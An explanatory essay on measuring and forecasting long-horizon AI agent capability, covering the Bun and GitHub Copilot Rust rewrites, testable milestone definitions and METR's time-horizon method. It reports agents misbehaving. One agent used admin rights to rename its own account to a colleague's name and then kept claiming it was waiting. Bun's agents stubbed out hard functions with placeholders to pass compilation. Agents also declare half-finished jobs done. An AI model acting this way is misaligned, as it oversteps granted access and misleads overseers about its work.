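# Long-Horizon Task Capability in Frontier AI: How to Tell When the Milestone Is Reached and What It Would Mean

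## What a long-horizon task is and what AI agents now do

A long-horizon task is one that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer, and whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Examples include translating a large program into another programming language and preparing a company's annual accounts. AI systems now attempt such tasks with limited supervision, mostly in software. Many forecasters treat reliable completion of long tasks as the next large milestone in AI progress, and some expect it within months.

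### Models, agents and harnesses

These systems are built around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to its input. Current models also accept images and other input. By itself, a model can only reply and cannot open a file or send a message.

Tool calls give it those abilities. The model writes a short request in a fixed format, for instance to run a command or load a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop like this until it stops. To repair a bug, an agent might search the code, open a file, change two lines, run the program, read the error message and try again.

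The harness is the software that runs the loop. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, Rogge and Munger, 2026) describes its other jobs in a programming tool, which are to assemble the model's input, offer the tools and interpret the tool calls. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the agent from the harness, while other researchers use "agent" for the two combined. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a test result reflects both the model and the harness.

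A model also has a context window, the amount of text and other input it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instructions, file contents and the results of earlier tool calls all take up space in the window, and a job that runs for days produces far more material than fits. The harness then has to summarise old material, drop it or store it elsewhere. The size of the window therefore doesn't by itself determine how long a task an agent can handle. With aggressive summarising, an agent can complete a long task using a small window, at some risk of losing an important detail. Even a very large window may not carry any information over from one session to the next.

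Much of the recent skill of agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. Programming has many of these because programmers already write test suites, which run parts of a program and compare the output with the right answer. Nobody has an equivalent check for a good business plan. Even in programming, long tasks are harder to learn from, because a single pass or fail mark after several hundred steps gives little information about which steps were good.

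### Three meanings of "long"

A "long" task for an agent may mean one that the agent spends a long time on, one that takes it many steps, or one that would take a person a long time. These measures can differ greatly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent worked in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository (the store that holds a project's files), then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for an answer. The run ended after 22 minutes with no repository, no server and the account still under the wrong name.

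This run was fairly long, at 98 actions. Only two changed anything outside the agent, the new account name and the message to the wrong person, and both were mistakes. The rest were mostly waiting. Wang and colleagues point out that a high step count is often a sign of error, since repeated failures can turn a 20-operation job into an 80-operation one. Token counts have the same weakness. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.

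Running time is also a poor guide to difficulty. It depends on the speed of the computers and on how many agents work in parallel, and an agent that runs for two days may spend most of that time repeating itself. So if a company says only how many hours its agent worked unattended, readers can't tell how much work it did.

Human time, the time a skilled person takes to do a task, does not depend on the agent. A task that takes a programmer eight hours is an eight-hour task whether an agent finishes it in ten minutes or fails after three days. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses human time to define its "time horizon", the length of task, in human time, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Human time does depend on which person does the task, since an engineer who wrote a program can change it much faster than one who opens it for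 the first time.

Adding up the time a person would need for each task is also misleading. Suppose an agent solves 95% of mathematics problems that take a person one hour each, and it receives 1,000 of them. A thousand copies of the agent could take one problem each and return about 950 right answers, often within minutes. A person would need 1,000 hours for the same set. Yet the agent has shown only that it can do one-hour tasks many times, because the problems don't depend on each other, the agent doesn't need to remember anything from one to the next, and each failure affects only one answer.

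In a coherent 1,000-hour task, a decision in the second week about how to store the data limits what anyone can do in the twentieth. If the decision was wrong and nobody noticed, much of the later work is wrong too. Adding workers at the start does not speed up steps that must wait for earlier ones. Wang and colleagues define a task as long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. As a rough test, if strangers could do the parts without seeing each other's work and still produce the whole, the task is probably not long-horizon.

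Many real projects fall between the problem set and the fully dependent task. Their parts can be worked on separately for a while, but then they have to fit together. Two large software projects in 2026 were of this type.

### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all of Bun, 535,496 lines of Zig excluding comments, into Rust in 11 days.

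*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner's own account, describes in detail how the work was divided. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A second document recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents began on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were at work. One copy wrote the code, and two others reviewed it in separate context windows. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Another copy then applied the corrections.

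For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched these loops, read their output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents began issuing version-control commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to get every part of the program to compile (pass the language's checks and become runnable), agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

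The agents first translated the files in parallel, treating them much like the 1,000 separate problems. The dependencies became a problem when the pieces had to work together. Parts of the new program relied on each other in circles, and once the agents had untangled the circles, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared. The code then had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun after confirming that the tests were really running and that the whole suite passed on all six supported platforms.

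Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. The time estimate is less reliable than the line count or the test results, because it is a guess by an Anthropic employee about work that nobody did by hand. It also covers the whole project, and no single agent held three engineer-years of work in its context window. The written guides, the loops and Sumner's supervision connected the agents' work.

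The program passed its tests, but Sumner lists 19 regressions, or things that used to work and broke, all since repaired. One came from a check that Zig runs in every version of a program but its Rust lookalike runs only in versions for developers. The check contained a line the program needed, so that line was missing from the version for users. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was sceptical about the larger claim. On 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, Bun still had no official release in Rust, and the project's bot had 2,475 proposed changes open, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Other evidence suggests that the rewrite was good enough for daily use in a major product well before its maintainers were ready to release it officially. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had been running on the Rust version since June, and Willison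 (2026), who examined an installed copy, found the number of an unreleased Bun version inside it.

### The GitHub Copilot rebuild

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, took a slower route for a job of similar size. In about 14.5 weeks, it moved the runtime of its Copilot agent from the programming language TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The runtime is itself a harness that manages sessions, tools and calls to models. Stephen Toub, the senior Microsoft engineer who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite on this scale was not affordable before agents.

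GitHub replaced one component at a time inside the live product, with the old and new languages running side by side, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes reviewed before they join the main code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team shipped 135 releases along the way. Users therefore tried each part soon after the agents wrote it, so mistakes had less time to affect later work.

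GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense. Agents wrote most of the code and Toub led the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let programs in other languages use the new runtime. No human read all 800,000 lines. Engineer's Codex relays Toub's accounting, which puts the port at about $120,000 in model use and three weeks of Toub's time. Without agents, it would have taken a whole team an estimated one to two years. The three weeks do not include the teammates' hours, so the saving in human labour, though clearly large, is smaller than that comparison suggests.

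In both jobs, the old program already defined what the new one should do, and automated tests could compare the two. Engineer's Codex considers rewrites especially well suited to agents because of this advantage, which most long tasks lack. It cautions, however, that agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour of the old system. A new product offers much less to check against, because people often discover what they want only by trying versions of it.

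### Where agents stand in December 2026

Frontier agents, those built on the most capable models, are now an ordinary part of software work. Some run for days and coordinate with other agents. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*, summarising GitHub's October 2026 annual report, reports that agents start more than 40% of pull requests, up from 17% in March. Agents do more than rewrite existing code. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* describes how seven people at Anthropic, working with coding agents, designed a new system for storing the company's code, built it along with a code-review tool, and moved the company onto both in five months. A similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, though it faced greater challenges. In all of these projects, people chose the goal and decided when the result was good enough to use. Agents can still lose track of an earlier decision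 or declare a half-finished job done. Chen and colleagues consider such failures central to the gap between what a model can do in one step and what it can reliably finish over many.

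## Stating the milestone so that it can be checked

The forecast that "models will reliably do long tasks within months" is too vague to test. A believer could say the Bun rewrite has already fulfilled it, while a sceptic could answer that Sumner supervised the agents throughout and that the rewrite still broke 19 things. They could agree on these facts and still disagree about the forecast, because they mean different things by "reliably" and "do". A testable version would specify six things: the kind of work, its length in human time, the success rate, the human help allowed, the cost, and a date with a named judge.

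### Choosing what goes in the blanks

The kind of work comes first because a model can be far better at one kind than at another. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Software has the advantage that programs can grade the results and records of past models go back years. But METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and few jobs consist of such tasks. Models are also weaker at work that depends on judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included such work in METR's latest tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none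 of the designs useful.

The forecaster also has to say whose time determines a task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, so an eight-hour task in METR's tests is a different amount of work from what an experienced employee does in eight hours. Eight hours is convenient because it is a working day and testers can still feasibly time people on tasks that long. A month would matter more to employers, but measured human times are scarce even for day-long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them.

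A forecaster should name a specific task length rather than a multiple such as "ten times longer than today". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

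A success rate of 50% is the easiest to measure, but few people would call an agent reliable if it failed half the time. METR also publishes figures for 80%, and says in its note on limits that some tasks need a rate of 98% or more, depending on how serious a failure would be. The forecaster should also say whether the percentage means the share of tasks the agent always completes or its chance of success on each task. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks near its time horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, a manager can learn which ones to withhold, which would be impossible if it were equally likely to fail on any task.

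METR's tests allow no human help, which makes the results easy to compare. Even a good contractor asks questions at work, though, so a forecaster might let the agent ask for missing facts but forbid anyone to correct its work. The rule on help makes a large difference, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks in the September post of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) needed at least one human intervention. Limiting the minutes of human help is better than limiting the number of interventions, since METR warns that an agent needing half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes a person longer to fix.

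If the milestone set no limit on cost, a company could meet it by running an agent hundreds of times and keeping the best attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, therefore require the AI to be at least as fast and as cheap as a person. That limit is sensible for a claim about replacing labour, and agents' costs are not always far below it. The median OpenAI researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, according to the November post of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

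Who judges the milestone matters because a company and outsiders can reach different answers from the same data. *AI is now building AI twice as fast* (Rodriguez) gives an example. Anthropic had defined a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it reported a speed-up of less than two. METR then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated a factor of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic has since stated that it has crossed the threshold, in a filing for its stock market listing. Outside judging has limits too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so readers have to rely on METR's word.

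A deadline also needs a rule for results published after it. METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model and doesn't test every model. The forecaster should say whether the model only has to be released by the deadline or whether the judge must also have published a result by then.

### Four public statements

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it said it had met that goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The "superhuman coder" comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, which accompanied the scenario, also contains a prediction about month-long software projects that is unusually specific about what the AI must do.

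| | Research intern | AI researcher | Superhuman coder | Month-long projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Well-defined research tasks | AI research, including the choice of questions | All coding in AI research, but not the choice of what to try | Software projects with clear instructions and tests |
| Human time | Includes tasks of "a few days" | Not given | Not given | About a month |
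| Success rate | Not given | Not given | Not given | 80% |
| Human help | Human direction | Human supervision | People set priorities | Instructions and tests supplied |
| Cost | Not given | Not given | 5% of the company's computing budget | No more than a person's |
| Date | September 2026 | March 2028 | A range of dates | Months after an earlier milestone |
| Judge | OpenAI | Not given | Not given | Not given |

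OpenAI defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The definition also lacks a success rate, which is at least as serious a problem. OpenAI's data indicate that agents succeed at harder research tasks than they did in January. But a system that finished one multi-day task in ten would fit the definition about as well as one that finished nine, and readers can't tell what result would have led OpenAI to report a failure.

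The researcher goal is even vaguer. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, whereas people choose the intern's tasks. OpenAI has not said how long the projects must be or how good the research must be. Unless it does so before March 2028, the public will again have to take the company's word that the goal has been met.

Lifland and Jurkovic define the superhuman coder by its output. Using 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, in every researcher's area of expertise. Together, the agents would produce at least 900 times the coding output of the human engineers. The definition doesn't need a separate success rate, because an agent that kept failing would not finish tasks at that speed.

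The milestone is hard to check from outside because the evidence would be in a company's internal records. A time horizon is a poor substitute because the two forecasters disagreed widely about what horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

The prediction about month-long projects is more specific. The AI must change up to 10,000 lines of code in projects of up to 20,000 lines, and succeed 80% of the time at human cost and speed. The forecasts count from when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering problems, by beating about 95% of human attempts. Lifland's median was 18 months, Jurkovic's was 16, and forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave 12.7. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, so faster progress would shorten them. Even with these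 details, nobody can mark the prediction wrong on a given day without first settling when AI mastered RE-Bench.

The forecasters also estimated how much longer AI would need if nobody supplied tests and the instructions were only a vague description. Lifland's median was 6 months, Jurkovic's was 3 and FutureSearch's was 18.3. Changing only the kind of work can therefore move the expected date by more than a year.

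A chart from AI 2027 showed AI completing software tasks several months long by late 2026, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam considers the chart badly wrong about real work inside AI companies. But the chart used the scale of METR's benchmark, so the forecast and the criticism are partly about different kinds of work. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

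### Running time mistaken for task length

The most common error is to use an agent's running time where the milestone calls for human time. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had built an entire application in that time with minimal oversight, and that the earlier Opus 4 had worked for seven hours. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone* describes the application as a workplace chat program of about 11,000 lines. A year later, Rodriguez wrote that the model had done this with "no human stepping in", which is a stronger claim than "minimal oversight".

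The agent ran for 30 hours, while METR put the same model's 50% time horizon, which is measured by how long tasks take people, at 1 hour 53 minutes. The two figures are compatible, but neither can be converted into the other. A programmer might need far more than 30 hours to write 11,000 lines of working code, since METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The programmer might also need less time than the agent if the agent spent much of its run repairing mistakes. In its announcement, Anthropic did not estimate the human time or report how many similar runs failed. The announcement is good evidence that the model could keep working for more than a day, but weak evidence about the length of task it could reliably finish.

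People also make the opposite mistake with METR's chart and take a two-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

### Three versions for June 2027

The forecast can now be written in forms that somebody could lose a bet on. An easy version concerns coding at 50%:

*By 30 June 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least eight hours on software tasks for a publicly available model, working without human help and at no more than a programmer's pay for the same task.*

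METR's estimate and a record of what the runs cost would settle this, provided the two sides agree that the central estimate counts. Otherwise they could argue about the margin of error. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so eight hours was well inside it. This version is of little interest as a prediction for 2027, because at least the part about length has very probably come true. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in the same update as the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

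Raising the rate to 95% makes the claim much harder to meet and to check:

*By 30 June 2027, a publicly available model will complete 95% of eight-hour software tasks in a test run by METR, under the same limits on help and cost.*

Estimating a 95% horizon from METR's existing results means extending a simple curve to a region where METR has little data, and METR cautions in its note on limits that the curve does not fit high success rates separately. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, the formula puts its 95% horizon at about one-thirtieth of its 50% horizon. The model would then need a 50% horizon of roughly 240 hours to manage eight-hour tasks at 95%.

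A direct count would be better evidence. If an agent passed all of 59 randomly chosen tasks, a tester could be 95% confident that its true success rate was above 95%. If it failed one, the tester would need 93 tasks for the same confidence. Both totals are well above the 31 long tasks that METR had in January 2026, although it has since added longer ones. The tester would also have to check that the tasks are possible, because if more than one in 20 were not, even a perfect agent would score below 95%.

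The version closest to what most people mean by the milestone leaves software tests behind:

*By 30 June 2027, a publicly available model will complete 80% of the eight-hour tasks in a named job, such as accountant at a particular firm, to the standard the firm requires of its staff, without human help and at no more than an accountant's pay.*

The accountancy claim needs a test on the firm's real work, because neither a METR time horizon nor a company's demonstration could settle it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran a test of this kind on six models, using real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard for an employee. For the accountancy claim, an outside tester should draw tasks at random from the firm's records, so that nobody can select the ones that suit an agent. The agent would get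 the files and accounts that the employee had. A manager would grade the agent's work and the staff's without knowing which was which, and would count anything that needed repair as a failure. The staff's pass rate should be published too, since people also make mistakes. With 50 tasks, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the two sides should agree on the number of tasks before the test begins.

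## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

Two of the three forecasts for June 2027 depend on METR's tests, and METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It addresses a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which report the percentage of questions a model gets right and so can't show much further progress once scores approach the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Developers then moved on to a harder test, but nobody can say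 how many times harder it is, so the two sets of scores can't be combined into one record of progress.

METR instead places tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, which is how long they take a person. Lee notes that GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours.

### From test runs to a time horizon

Each METR task consists of written instructions, a computer to work on and a program that scores the result. An easy task might be to look up a fact on Wikipedia. Lee describes a task of about eight hours in which the agent must write code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, without changing what the program does. One of the longest tasks, at about 30 hours, is to repair the software that steers a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

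METR pays skilled people, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people try each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which gives one very slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. When too few people succeed, an expert sets the time. Fithian counts 29% of the tasks in METR's January 2026 set as having expert-set times.

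To test a new model, METR first tries it on a small set of practice tasks to find a harness that suits it, so that a poor harness doesn't lower its score. It then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set, with a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores those where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve through the successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

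*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. This is the previous section's formula rearranged, so *h* is again the 50% horizon and *β* the steepness. It is easier to use when rewritten in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

The log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by the same number, whether the task goes from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. For each model, METR finds the *h* and *β* that best fit the results. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that 20 versions of one puzzle don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

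Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 70% of attempts at one-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the short tasks and 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1, on the longer ones. Making the task four times as long divides the odds by 3.86, so *β* is ln 3.86 / ln 4, or about 0.97. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, so the odds must fall by another factor of 2.33, which happens on this curve at about 2.4 hours. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is about 35 minutes and the chance of success on an eight-hour task is 24%. METR fits the curve to hundreds of runs instead of two points.

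METR then estimates how much the result depends on the tasks it chose. It draws random samples from its own task families, tasks and runs, fits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. Extra runs of the same task do little to narrow this range, and new tasks help more, because an agent that has failed a task five times will usually fail it a sixth time. Fithian's calculations imply that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a single task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

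### Three sets of tasks

The first set had 170 tasks, which Witkin breaks down by source in *Against the METR graph*. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks from the HCAST collection that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven were RE-Bench tasks that take at least eight hours each. With this set, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

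Most of the tasks behind that result took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and models were catching up. In January 2026, METR released a second set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, one fewer than before. Measured human times are therefore scarcest at the task lengths the leading models have now reached.

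The table gives 50% horizons on both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. All rows but the last show METR's January figures. The last row shows the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee reported in April, after METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

| Model | First set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
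| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 12 hours (5–66) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35% between the two measurements, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance, though it had also switched testing software. The new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, so they don't contradict the old ones. But they make progress look faster, because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

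The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting date than on the choice of tasks. On the January task set, with the old results used for the earliest models, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow about 3.6 times at the slowest rate and 17 times at the fastest. The starting date also explains why accounts of the same chart give different figures. Newsroom America, for instance, gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023, rather than the seven months in the first paper.

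METR's third set, TH2, appeared in November 2026 with the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. The update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. This agrees with the earlier measurements since 2023, which is some evidence that the fast trend didn't come from one particular choice of tasks. The evidence isn't fully independent, because METR chose the tasks in each case and used the same kind of scale.

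Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still had no published horizon when METR added its last results on the January set, so a model's absence from the chart is not evidence about its ability.

### Why METR distrusts figures above 16 hours

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. It had few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do. A METR employee reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the model solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The results showed that the model's horizon was long but set only a weak upper bound on it, so the confidence interval extends to 66 hours.

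Long horizons are hard to measure precisely with only a few long tasks. If *β* is 1, close to the value in the worked example, a model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed at 67% of tasks that take a human 16 hours, or about 13 out of 19. A model with a 64-hour horizon would succeed at 80%, or about 15. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only two or three successes, and a faulty scoring program or a lucky guess could account for one of those. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

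As models approach the top of an ordinary benchmark such as MMLU, their scores bunch together and the test clearly no longer separates them. Near the top of METR's scale, the estimates can instead leap upwards, which looks like a sudden acceleration in AI. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

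The same problem recurred with the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart together with the 16-hour warning. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model a horizon of about 16 hours. Its 80% horizon, which Naam puts at about four hours, is less affected because METR has more tasks of that length.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR's usual four attempts per task would bring that to $32,000, and some would fail and yield no usable time. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. Other test makers have the same trouble. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many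 academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, and argues that each new generation of tests costs more than the last.

METR can avoid most of the expense by estimating human times, as it did for most of its long tasks in January. The result then depends on how well experts can estimate the length of a job that nobody has done, and software projects often take longer than estimated. More money would not solve every problem, either. A month-long task usually involves other people and changing goals, and Lee points out that people may not agree afterwards on whether it was done well. If METR keeps its tasks self-contained and easy to score, they will look less like real month-long jobs as they get longer.

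### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes a human makes it harder by the same amount, however long the task is. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it. They then fitted a flexible curve, instead of METR's straight line, to show how difficulty rises with human time.

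The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. To test whether the flat stretch was an accident of the data, the 79 task families were divided into five groups, and the curve was fitted to four groups at a time and used to predict the results in the fifth. Averaged over the five groups, the curve beat a straight-line model on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 generation. For some of these models, the horizon estimated from the curve falls outside METR's confidence interval.

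For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same answers, and Fithian and Nguyen say they do not dispute the exponential trend. Their reanalysis also gives it some support. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and rescaled the result to fit METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's own. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the exact conversion from difficulty to hours.

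The criticism matters more for tasks longer than any METR had in January. The step from 30 hours to 300 may not be as hard as the step from 3 hours to 30. Difficulty could level off again, perhaps because someone who can manage a week-long software project already has most of the skills for a month-long one. Horizons would then rise quickly with little real progress. If difficulty rose more steeply instead, horizons would stall while models continued to improve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) extends the doubt to benchmarks in general. A higher score usually means a better model, but the gap between two scores may be a poor measure of how much better it is, which makes it hard to tell whether progress is speeding up.

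The best reply is that an uneven scale can still be useful. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall and, unlike a bare ability score, it has units that people understand. Fithian and Nguyen propose keeping time horizons but publishing them beside a plot of difficulty against human time, so readers can see where the scale is flat.

This defence works for software but is weaker elsewhere. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video, however easy the question about it is, and METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Fithian also cites a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Where human time is a poor measure of difficulty, a time horizon has little meaning even if it is calculated correctly.

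### Witkin's case against the tasks and the timings

Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. Part of the argument rests on METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, no other agents take part, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. Few tasks penalise a single mistake or require the agent to economise on a scarce resource. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 such factors, which they called "messiness". On the messier half, no model they tested in 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

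METR accepts that agents do worse on messy tasks, so the dispute is about how much this matters. The 30% figure comes from older models with horizons of about an hour or less, and Opus 4.6 later reached 12 hours. METR has also found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though horizon lengths differ greatly between them. These points suggest that messiness lowers the horizon at any given date without necessarily stopping its growth, but they don't show how well current agents do on messy work, which requires a different kind of test.

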